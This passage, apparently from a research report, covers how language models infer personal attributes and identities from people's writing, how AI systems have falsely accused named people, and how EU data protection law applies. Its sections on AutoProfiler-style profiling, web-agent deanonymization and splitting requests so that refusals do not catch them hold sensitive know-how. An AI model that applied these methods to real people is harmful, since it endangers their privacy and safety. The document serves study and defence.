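Yukhymenko and colleagues found that people can hardly tell the synthetic comments from real ones. In a study with 40 participants, 51.9% of the judgments were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But a comment can look real without containing the clues that a real person in that position would leave.

### Which posts give a person away

Later systems mostly do better than a model that reads all the comments once. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, in which several copies of a model share the work of reading a long history in small batches, collecting details and resolving contradictions. The table gives the percentage of attributes that models got right with and without AutoProfiler.

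| Attribute | GPT-4, one reading, real Reddit users | GPT-4, one reading, SynthPAI | GPT-4 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Birthplace | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
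| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

Dividing up the work improved GPT-4's inferences most for occupation. GPT-5 came out after SynthPAI, so its training data may include some of the benchmark.

Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on the comments of 250 real Reddit users, without telling it which attributes to look for. It found an average of 86 details per user, and more than half of the details were about sensitive matters such as health or family. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and accepted nearly all. Again, they could judge only whether the comments supported a detail, not whether it was true.

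In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which posts make an inference possible. Their system turns a user's history into a network of places, activities and other topics, each linked to the post it came from. When it infers an attribute, it cites the posts it used.

Using GPT-4o, GraphProfiler got 86.7% of the attributes right in SynthPAI and 84.6% in PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories, where the test covered 208 users and about 93,600 comments. The PANDORA labels are better than those in the earlier Reddit study because they come from the users themselves, who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames. Khan and colleagues removed comments that stated either one directly. However, they tested only these two attributes on PANDORA, and random guessing would get half of the answers about sex right. On the 143 users for whom all the methods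 gave an answer, having GPT-4o read everything at once was more accurate than GraphProfiler (94.8% compared with 85.3%), though it failed on a few of the longest histories.

Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same benchmark. In Khan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got 88.7% of SynthPAI right in a single reading. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.6% for the same model on essentially the same task. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 attributes, and they counted an answer as correct if it gave an age range containing the true age, or the right country instead of the right city. Those choices probably explain most of the 18-point gap, which is larger than the differences between many of the models.

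GraphProfiler's citations are more informative than its accuracy. On PANDORA, a typical inference cited only about 3% of a user's posts. Khan and colleagues tested whether the inferences depended on these posts. From each dataset, they took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and repeated the inference. As a control, they deleted the same number of posts at random.

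| Dataset | Still correct after random deletion | Still correct after deleting cited posts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthPAI | 80.9% | 66.4% |
| PANDORA | 88.3% | 73.3% |

Removing a few random posts from a long history lowered the score on PANDORA by 12 points, which is more than such a small loss should cause. A likely reason is that the system doesn't always give the same answer twice. The test began with correct answers only, so any change could only lower the score. The cited posts therefore account for only about 15 points of the drop in each dataset. In one case, the system inferred a low income from posts about budgeting, part-time work and being a student. It kept that answer after the random deletion but changed it to "medium" without the cited posts.

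Models still made about two thirds or more of the inferences after the posts cited for them were removed. People repeat themselves, so other posts often contain similar clues.

### From attributes to identity

Few of these attributes are relational facts. Benchmarks test whether a model can infer someone's occupation or marital status, but not their employer or spouse. No published study seems to have measured how well models infer a tie between two people from what they have written. The closest work is on identifying the writer.

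Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on this, described in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each member's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

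The researchers left employers, universities and the names of people connected to the member in the summaries, because they judged these too broad to identify anyone on their own. Relational facts may therefore have contributed heavily to the identifications, although the study did not test them separately. Lermen and colleagues also cite older research that identified members of a social network from the pattern of their connections alone. The 67% figure is probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous, since everyone in the study had made their identity public.

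The amount of text matters a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and had models match users across the sets. At a setting where 90% of its matches were right, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Success also depends on whether there is anyone to find. Let π be the share of writers who really do appear among the candidates. Let h be the share of these writers whom the system matches correctly and w the share whom it matches to the wrong person. Let f be the share of the remaining writers, who have no true match, to whom it assigns one anyway. Then

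share of matches that are right = πh ÷ (πh + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose h is 40%, w is 2% and f is 1%.

| Writers who have a true match (π) | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

The system is equally good in every row, but when true matches are rare, most of its answers attribute a writer's words to the wrong person. This could start a false story about a real person.

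Lermen and colleagues report that when only one writer in 10,000 has a true match, their system can still find at least 9% of the matchable writers, with 90% of its matches right. They tested only 5,000 writers without a match, which is too few to support this claim. To reach that accuracy, the system could falsely match only about one in a million such writers. Even if it made no false matches among the 5,000, its actual rate of false matches could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and more than 98% of its matches would then be wrong.

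### A name and a text together

Models can infer most attributes far more accurately from a person's writing than from their name. Given just the names of ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o was right in about a tenth of its answers about their jobs and degrees, whereas GPT-4 got about 70% of occupations and education levels right from Reddit comments. The Reddit test somewhat exaggerates this gap because it included only facts that a reader could infer. Text adds little to a first name when models infer a person's sex.

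A system that has both a name and a text can do better than either source allows alone. Suppose a Portuguese marine biologist could work for any of 500 employers, each equally likely. From Ana's name alone, a model gives Firm X a probability of 10%, because it has a faint link from the staff page. From her forum posts alone, it also gives Firm X 10%, because she describes her work and ten firms fit the description. If the two clues are independent, they combine like this:

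odds from both = (odds from name × odds from text) ÷ odds before any clue

Multiplying the odds from the two clues (0.111 each, for a probability of 10%) and dividing by the base odds (0.002, for 1 in 500) gives odds of about 6.2, or a probability of 86%. The name suggests several other employers, but the posts fit few of them, and Firm X is the one that both clues favour. If the clues overlap, for example because both only suggest that Ana is a Portuguese consultant, the probability stays near 10%, and a system that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

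A text can also help a model tell apart people who share a name. Posts about seagrass, for example, make it less likely that Ana won a translation prize. The text may also help the model recall stored facts that it can't retrieve from the name alone.

The best evidence for such a combined effect comes from well-known people. Du and colleagues collected posts from verified Twitter accounts and used a commercial tool to mask names, places, organizations and numbers. AutoProfiler built a profile from what was left. GPT-4, told that the profile described a public figure, named the right person 92% of the time. It did this by combining clues from the posts with information about the person stored in its weights. This would work much less well for Ana, because the weights contain little about her.

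For less famous people, a web search can replace stored knowledge. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested models on usernames from X, including those of 1,384 survey participants. The models found the accounts' posts and inferred demographic details with what the researchers call reasonable accuracy. The researchers also warn of possible gender and political biases against accounts with few posts. This may be because a model with little text to read leans on stereotypes, as it does when it has only a name.

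The recipient of a message usually has the sender's name as well as the text, which an AI assistant may now have written. *InferPriv* (2026) is a benchmark that measures what such messages reveal about the sender. A second model reads only the outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. These include what a practical request implies, but not the request itself. For example, if Ana's assistant asks a hotel for a fridge to store her insulin, the private attribute is the diabetes she probably has, not her need for a fridge.

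No published study seems to have compared models' answers about the same people when given only a name, only a text, or both. Such a study would need volunteers who could confirm the answers, and a control that paired each text with another volunteer's name. If swapping the names barely changed the model's answers about employers, the model would be inferring them from the text, and a correct answer would not be evidence of a stored link between the name and the employer.

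### Defences

Removing names and places from a text does not stop models from inferring personal facts about its writer. After Staab and colleagues ran their dataset of Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizing tool, GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%. Across all the attributes the tool covered, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest facts but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, because those depended on indirect clues such as regional expressions.

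People also find it hard to tell what a model can infer from a text, and to hide it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts from SynthPAI and asked them which attributes a model could infer. Participants spotted the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They then learned the attribute and rewrote the text to hide it. Their rewrites succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's.

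Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least successful. Vaguer or more general wording worked better, as when one participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree". The researchers estimated these differences from 124 rewrites, chosen so that about half were successful. The estimates therefore show which approaches work better but not how often each works.

Yan and colleagues developed a more thorough automatic rewriter. It finds the words that contribute most to an inference, has a model explain how it reached its guess, and changes the text accordingly. On SynthPAI, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for an earlier rewriting method. It works best for facts with many possible values. With the much weaker Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for sex. That is about as low as it can go if the model still guesses,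 because a random guess about sex is right about half the time.

For this reason, the researchers added a second defence, which appends a short string to the text to make a model likely to refuse the request. With both defences, accuracy on the open models in their main test fell below 5%. But finding the string requires access to a model's output probabilities, and anyone can delete it. Those models still inferred 18% to 31% of the attributes from the rewritten text alone.

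Developers could also train their models to refuse such requests. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and OpenAI's and Meta's refused none. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because identifying someone can be split into steps, such as summarising a page or comparing two profiles, that look like ordinary uses of a model. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to their users' posts.

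## What false links have done to named people

Some people whom AI systems have falsely described have complained to regulators or gone to court. Their cases record what the system wrote and which parts were true. Because people complain about the worst answers, the cases show how true and false details combine but not how often. No outsider seems to have traced how a model produced any of these answers, so the origins suggested here are best guesses.

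### A murder story with the right home town

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority and pointed out that the false story contained several accurate details about his life (noyb, 2025).

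| Detail in the answer | True or false | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| He is Norwegian | True | Inference from the name |
| The family's home is in Trondheim | True of his home town | Recall, or a guess at a large city |
| He has three sons | True | Recall, or chance |
| Two of the sons are 7 and 10 | The age gap is close to the real one | Recall, or chance |
| He murdered two sons in December 2020 | False | The pattern of crime reports, or a mix-up with another case |
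| He received 21 years in prison | False | Follows from the invented crime, since 21 years is Norway's usual maximum |

How strongly the matches favour recall over chance depends on how many invented life stories ChatGPT produced, which only OpenAI could estimate. About one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim. Suppose a model with no information about a man gives him three sons one time in 50, and gives two of them the right age gap one time in 5. It would then get all three details right once in 6,250 answers. If 10,000 Norwegians had received invented life stories, one or two of them would have seen a match this close, and they would have had the most reason to complain.

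ChatGPT could also have recalled details about Arve Hjalmar Holmen only if they appeared in a source, such as a local newspaper's birthday greetings, and noyb doesn't discuss whether one exists. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* treats the origin of the false story as an open question. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* speculates that the false accusation followed the pattern of crime stories in the training text. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because people usually ask "Who is...?" about someone in the news, and private citizens often get into the news through a tragedy. If the same version of ChatGPT had invented similar murder stories for other Norwegian names, that would have suggested a template, but nobody seems to have run this test.

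It is probably too late to run it now. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI attributes the false answer to an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it has since updated. When Neowin asked the same question, ChatGPT listed people called Arve Holmen with businesses in Norway and included a caveat that they might not be the same person. This is better than merging possible namesakes.

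Holmen had first complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. It also argued that Norway should handle the case itself because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission nevertheless became the lead authority, according to noyb's case page. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, the page still listed the complaint as pending, with no update since 30 June 2025.

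### The reporter described as the offender

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who spent years covering criminal trials, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 to see how it described his culture blog. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a dishonest undertaker who had exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which draws on a report by the broadcaster SWR. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* traces these claims to defendants in cases he had reported on.

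Bernklau did have a link to each case, but Copilot got his role wrong. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. A system that ties names to nearby words would then connect the journalist with the crime. Copilot also searches the web, so the error may come from articles it had just found rather than from the model's weights.

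The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* reports that Copilot also gave out Bernklau's contact details, and that the false claims reportedly returned after being removed. The correct contact details made the false accusation more dangerous, because anyone who believed it also knew how to find him.

In 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. According to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim, but he dropped the threatened lawsuit, mainly because of the cost. A newer version of ChatGPT gave a revised description of him, and the old one returned an error message when asked about him.

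heise online warns that lawyers, judges and others whose names appear in reports of crimes could face the same problem. Illustrators belong on the list. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, describes how Google's AI summaries picked up the name of a graphic designer from a newspaper story about the case of Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970. The designer had drawn the picture that went with the story.

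A reader could have correctly inferred from Copilot's answer that Bernklau had some connection with these trials. The same inference from ChatGPT's answer would have wrongly connected Holmen with a child murder. Both answers contained confident false accusations alongside accurate personal details, so only outside evidence could show which one contained a real link.

### Publishers mixed up with other firms

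In January 2026, Google suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when people searched for the online shop of a Munich publisher. People who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above its search results. One overview began with "Yes" and falsely linked the publisher to dishonest business practices and subscription traps. Another falsely claimed that the shop sent unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

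Most of the serious accusations seem to have belonged to other firms. The mix-up probably happened because one of those firms has a name like the shop's. Both names join a German word for a publishing business to the number 24. The overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. However, some complaints about poor service resembled real customer reviews of the publisher, so the overviews probably combined material about several businesses.

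The publisher and its subsidiary went to court. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich regional court issued an interim injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the pages in its own words and added claims that none of them made. Three further parts of their reasoning matter for invented links:

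- If Google weren't liable for the false link, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website had stated it.
- Readers could check the sources, but the overview was complete in itself and gave them no reason to. If they had to check every link, the feature would lose much of its value.
- The risk remained after the text changed. A later overview told readers not to confuse the shop with the other firm, but the judges saw no guarantee that the false version wouldn't return. A similar text had appeared on 10 February, eight days after the publishers' lawyers first complained.

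The publishers won on some points, but the court refused to ban a statement that the main publisher worked with a debt collector. That claim isn't damaging in itself, so the publisher had to show that it was false, but had not done so. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

Data protection law played no part in the decision because the GDPR covers people, not companies. The judges relied on the German right of personality, which protects both, so their reasoning could probably help someone in Bernklau's position.

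Other German decisions suggest limits on this liability. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one from the Berlin II regional court on 1 June. A perfume maker had objected to overviews that named its brands beside cheaper imitations. The Berlin judges found no trademark use by Google, partly because the text largely reflected the search results and linked each statement to one. The two cases involved different areas of law, but the contrast suggests that a provider runs a greater legal risk when its AI adds a connection that its sources don't contain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, mentions a surgeon whose similar claim failed, although the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable.

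### Lawsuits in the United States

By 15 November 2026, none of the main US suits had led to an award of damages, according to yam News. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT, summarising a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely described him as a treasurer accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. He lost in May 2025. The court found that the journalist hadn't believed the false claim, and that Walters had shown neither negligence by OpenAI nor harm to himself. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over the false claim that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot, and settled in August 2025. His second suit, against Google, whose models falsely accused him of sexual assault, is continuing in Delaware. On 24 July 2026, a judge there refused to dismiss it but did not decide whether Google is liable. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google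 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River puts its losses from Google's alleged defamation in 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to a state court on procedural grounds.

The Walters error differs from the others because the journalist had asked about a document, not about Walters, and the model supplied his name itself. Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights, so the model may have produced his name because it associated him with the subject, but the name could also have come from elsewhere.

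### Why true details make a false one believable

Holmen told reporters that he was most afraid of people reading the false story and thinking there was "no smoke without fire". A neighbour who read it could confirm the town and the three sons from memory. Those correct details are weak evidence for the rest of the story, because a language model can put accurate family details and an invented crime in the same sentence. They would be better evidence in a newspaper article, because a reporter who got the family right had probably spoken to somebody who knew them.

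The difference can be large. Suppose the details match 95% of the time if the model had some real record of the person, and 0.1% of the time if it invented everything. The table compares a reader who considers only a true report or a complete invention with one who also considers a mixture of the two. The starting probabilities are illustrative.

| Explanation of the story | First reader, before checking | First reader, after checking | Second reader, before checking | Second reader, after checking |
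|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 10% | 99% | 10% | 18% |
| Real family details, invented crime | not considered | not considered | 45% | 82% |
| Invented throughout | 90% | 1% | 45% | under 0.1% |

The first reader becomes almost certain of a false accusation. The second learns that the model probably had some record of the family, but learns little about whether the crime happened, because the details would match whether it was real or invented.

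Many readers are probably closer to the first. *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, by Li, Yi and Chen (2025), argues that treating invented content as a technical failure understates the problem, partly because it can be so fluent. Readers may also not realise that an AI wrote the text. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% recognised that they had.

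In the Walters case, the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the false summary as fact, but the Munich judges thought that ordinary users had no reason to doubt the overview. Most people who look up a neighbour or a job applicant are more like the users in the Munich case, because they have no court document to compare with the answer, as the journalist did.

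### When the guess is right

A model can also harm someone by guessing correctly. Suppose Ana Example has left a violent partner and taken a new job in another city, and no web page mentions it. Forty firms might employ someone with her skills. If her former partner phones five of them at random, he has a 12.5% chance of finding her. If he asks a model for the five most likely firms and its list includes the right one 60% of the time, his chance rises to 60%. A leaked address would let him find her without phoning anyone, but the model's guesses also put her in danger.

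The person asking cares whether the detail is true and easy to check. A guess doesn't have to be very likely, as long as checking it takes little effort.

Correct guesses about private facts are also hard for the person to respond to. Suppose a model falsely states that Ana has a criminal record and correctly guesses that she has epilepsy, which she keeps private. If she denies the first claim and doesn't respond to the second, people may take her silence as confirmation. She also has no leaked document to get taken down, and the model may make the same guess for the next person who asks.

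## Whether an inferred or invented link counts as personal data

In the EU, Ana Example could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Lawmakers wrote it largely with records such as customer files in mind. A model that names Ana's partner may have no record of the relationship, so lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the GDPR applies to the model, to its answer or to both.

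### The rules that matter

The table applies the relevant rules to an invented case, in which a chatbot falsely states that Ana works for a political party.

| Rule | What it provides | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 5) | Companies must keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors | The provider may have to act even if she never complains |
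| Access (Article 15) | People can ask whether a company is processing data about them, and get a copy | She can ask what the provider holds about her |
| Rectification (Article 16) | People can have inaccurate data corrected | She can ask for Firm X to replace the party |
| Erasure (Article 17) | People can have data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions for free expression and other interests | She can ask the provider to delete the claim |
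| Specially protected data (Article 9) | Companies may not process data revealing political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and similar matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies | The claim may break this rule, because the job suggests her politics |

A company normally has a month to act on a request and can extend this by two months.

A statement can be personal data even if it is false. The right to rectification would be pointless if the law didn't cover false statements, and the EU's data protection authorities wrote in a 2007 joint opinion that information doesn't have to be true or proven to count as personal data. The false claim that Ana publishes with Rui Sample is therefore information about both of them, and either could object to it.

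A task force of the same authorities examined ChatGPT and reported in May 2024 that warning users about errors helps but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule, though a provider might argue that nobody should expect accuracy from a model that only produces likely text.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model contains no personal data. It said that the weights hold mathematical relations between tokens, and that a token such as a fragment of a surname carries no information about anyone. The Danish authority took a similar view, according to Staufer. Hamburg still applies the GDPR to what people type into a chatbot and to the chatbot's answers. Under this view, Ana could ask the company running the chatbot to correct an answer, but not to remove anything from the weights.

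The argument that a single token carries no information about anyone is weak, because the same is true of each letter in a personnel file. The test is whether the weights together can reproduce a fact about a person, and for well-known people they clearly can. Hamburg's view is closer to the truth for someone like Ana. GPT-4o was rarely right about the relatives, partners and employers of ordinary EU residents, even with a hint. If a model calls Ana Portuguese because of her surname, the weights need only contain a rule about surnames, and the information about Ana first appears in the answer.

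The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that whether a model's weights count as personal data has to be judged model by model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract data about people in the training text, or obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident. In assessing that chance, the developer has to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

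The difference between recall and guessing therefore matters legally. Luo and colleagues found that three small models produced contact details absent from their training text about as often as details that were in it. A developer could use such a result to argue that correct addresses in a model's output aren't leaks. Without the comparison, those addresses would look like evidence against the developer.

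The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the scale of use makes one hard to choose. If a model leaked a real detail in one of every 100,000 answers, a service that answered 100 million questions about people each day would leak 1,000 details a day.

The Board's test is a poor fit for invented links because it concerns people whose data was in the training text, and nobody can extract a co-authorship that no page mentions. The test matters for invented links mainly because, if a model fails it, the GDPR would apply to the model file as well as the answers. The Board accepts that an authority could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

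### Whether an invented answer counts

Staufer first defined personal data in a model as a factual association that someone can recover by questioning the model. Staufer and Morehouse later dropped the condition that the association be factual. They recommend that policymakers treat consistent output about a person as personal data whether or not it is correct, because the model keeps linking the same claim to the person's name.

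Anyone can measure consistency by asking a model questions, while outsiders can rarely prove that a model recalled something. But a consistent answer can have nothing to do with the person, as the default phone number "+1" shows. A claim that appears in only a few answers can also do serious damage. If a chatbot falsely mentions a fraud conviction in 5% of its answers about Ana, about 50 out of every 1,000 people who ask about her will read it. The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen could have been a rare answer of this kind.

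In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks argue instead that a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. If someone asks for a comic story in which Ana robs a bank, no sensible reader will take the robbery as information about her. In a biography, the same robbery would count as personal data even if the model mentioned it only once.

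Counting a single false output as personal data seems closer to the text of the GDPR, which covers "any information" and doesn't require repetition. One false sentence about Ana in a company's database would be personal data, so one from a chatbot probably should be too. Whether the model repeats the claim consistently is more useful for deciding what the company has to do, since it can't remove a claim from a model that will probably never make it again.

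The appearance test is hard to apply because someone must decide whose impression matters, and the Georgia and Munich courts disagreed about whether readers would believe an AI's false claims. Renze's AI-written memoir would be another hard case, because the prompts asked for scenes to fit a quotation but the results read like memories. The test would also give companies an incentive to label everything as possibly fictional, which would undercut the task force's view that a warning isn't enough.

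### Eight kinds of error about people

If false answers are personal data, the accuracy rule applies to them. Magnussen and Böhme's opinion paper *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (2026) sorts such errors into eight kinds, drawing on incident databases, noyb's complaints, and research on hallucination, shared names and outdated information. The examples about Ana below are invented, and all of the statements are false.

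| Kind | What goes wrong | False statement about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The claim has no basis | She is married to a man she has never met |
| Role | The event is real but her part in it is wrong | She won a prize that she helped to judge |
| Relation | The link is real but of another kind | She publishes with Rui Sample, a fellow speaker |
| Identity | The model confuses people with similar names | She won her namesake's translation prize |
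| Time | The claim is outdated or has the wrong date | She still works at Laboratory Y |
| Location | The place is wrong | She lives in Porto |
| Context | The model moves information into the wrong setting | She believes that whales can talk, a line from her children's story |
| Inference | The model draws a wrong conclusion about her | She is Catholic, because many Portuguese people are |

Magnussen and Böhme classify a relationship that a model invents from nothing as an error of "fact" and reserve "relation" for real links that the model misdescribes, so the distinction matches the dispute between the guessing and stored-links views. One of their examples is the false statement that Celina Euchner is married to the rapper Kontra K, whom she had interviewed. They also note that Walters, whom ChatGPT falsely described as treasurer of a gun rights group, had received an award from that group,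 which makes it more likely that a real link brought up his name.

These cases can't show how often false relationships are based on real ones, because Magnussen and Böhme found few documented incidents and did not trace how the models produced the claims.

Magnussen and Böhme would judge a model by whether it preserves the information it receives. If Firm X's staff page wrongly lists Ana as a chemist, a model that repeats this has not introduced an error by their standard. The GDPR is stricter in one respect, because the data is inaccurate whoever made the mistake. But the GDPR requires only reasonable steps to correct errors, and a provider could argue that it had no reason to doubt the page.

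### When a partner's name is specially protected

A relational fact can reveal something it doesn't mention. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published information from the declarations online. One director refused to submit a declaration.

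The Court held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation, because readers can deduce it. Publishing the name therefore counts as processing specially protected data, even though the declaration does not include the person's orientation. The Court also ruled out publishing partners' names online under the Lithuanian law, because this went further than was necessary to prevent conflicts of interest.

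A chatbot that names Maria Placeholder as Ana's partner gives readers the same basis for a deduction. Two later judgments suggest that the name need not be certain or even correct. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court stated that the ban on processing specially protected data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated orders for medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers had bought them for themselves. None of these cases involved a language model, so it is unclear how far the reasoning extends to one.

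Naming an invented partner may be harder to justify than naming a real one. The GDPR makes an exception for data that the person has clearly made public, which could cover an actor's marriage if she discusses it in interviews, but can't cover a relationship that doesn't exist.

Taken literally, though, the ruling would require an exception for most biographies, because the name of almost any husband or wife suggests a sexual orientation and many surnames suggest an ethnic origin. The Court had already limited the ban for search engines in 2019, holding that it applies to their links only when they review a request from the person concerned. Chatbot providers may ask for the same treatment. The Munich judges' view that an AI Overview is Google's own statement counts against them, although their case concerned a different area of law.

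False accusations of crime, like those against Holmen and Martin Bernklau, don't fall under this ban. Article 10 separately restricts who may process data about criminal convictions.

### Three answers about Ana

Staufer and Morehouse turn their proposal into a series of questions for deciding which rights apply. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about her employer, her partner and her brother, wording each question 20 different ways.

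The model names Firm X in 19 answers, and her staff page is in the training text. It names Maria Placeholder as her partner in 17 answers. This is true, but the two women keep it private, and the training text only lists them as organisers of the same street festival, at the same address. The model also gives her a brother, though she has none, and his name changes almost every time.

| Question | Firm X | Maria Placeholder | The brother |
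|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer linked to an identifiable person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What type of data is it? | Indirect, from another source | Inferred, because it is consistent | Guessed |
| Does the right of access apply? | Yes | No | No |
| Does rectification apply? | Yes | To a limited extent | No |
| Does erasure apply? | Yes | To a limited extent | No |
| Could an exception apply? | Perhaps, if the public has an interest in her work | Unlikely for a private person | No right to limit |
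| What remedy is feasible? | A corrected page, a filter or unlearning | Mainly a filter | None needed |

The employer is an easy case only because the example shows where the answer came from. In practice, Ana would see a consistent answer, which the model might have either recalled or inferred. She has a right of access if the model recalled it from a source, but she might need that access to find the source.

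The results for the partner are the least satisfactory, because naming Maria could put Ana in danger, yet the procedure gives Ana no right of access and has no step for specially protected data. There may be a practical reason to limit access, since a provider could list its model's inferences about Ana only by prompting the model, which would create new ones. But if consistent output should count as personal data, as Staufer and Morehouse recommend, it is odd to exclude it from the right that lets people find out about it.

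Rectification wouldn't help Ana either, because the claim is true. If the model had named the wrong partner, she could have corrected it only by telling the company about Maria. Erasure suits both situations better, but Staufer and Morehouse don't explain how limited it should be. Maria has the same interest in having the claim deleted, but the procedure handles only one person at a time.

The result is sensible for the brother because the model's answers contain no stable claim that the provider could remove. But the same rule would leave Ana without a remedy if one answer in 20 included an accusation of fraud against her.

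### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), it would have amended the GDPR so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Whether the data was personal would depend on whether the organisation holding it could identify that individual.

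This would probably have made little difference to a biography of Ana, because it names her. It might have mattered more for weights and training text, where a developer could argue that it has no realistic way to identify the people in them.

Data protection authorities objected, and the EU's own supervisor warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states, agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council's text would also clarify when a person is identifiable and add safeguards to a proposed exemption that would let companies process sensitive data while developing and running AI systems. That exemption could matter more for an inferred partner than a new definition would.

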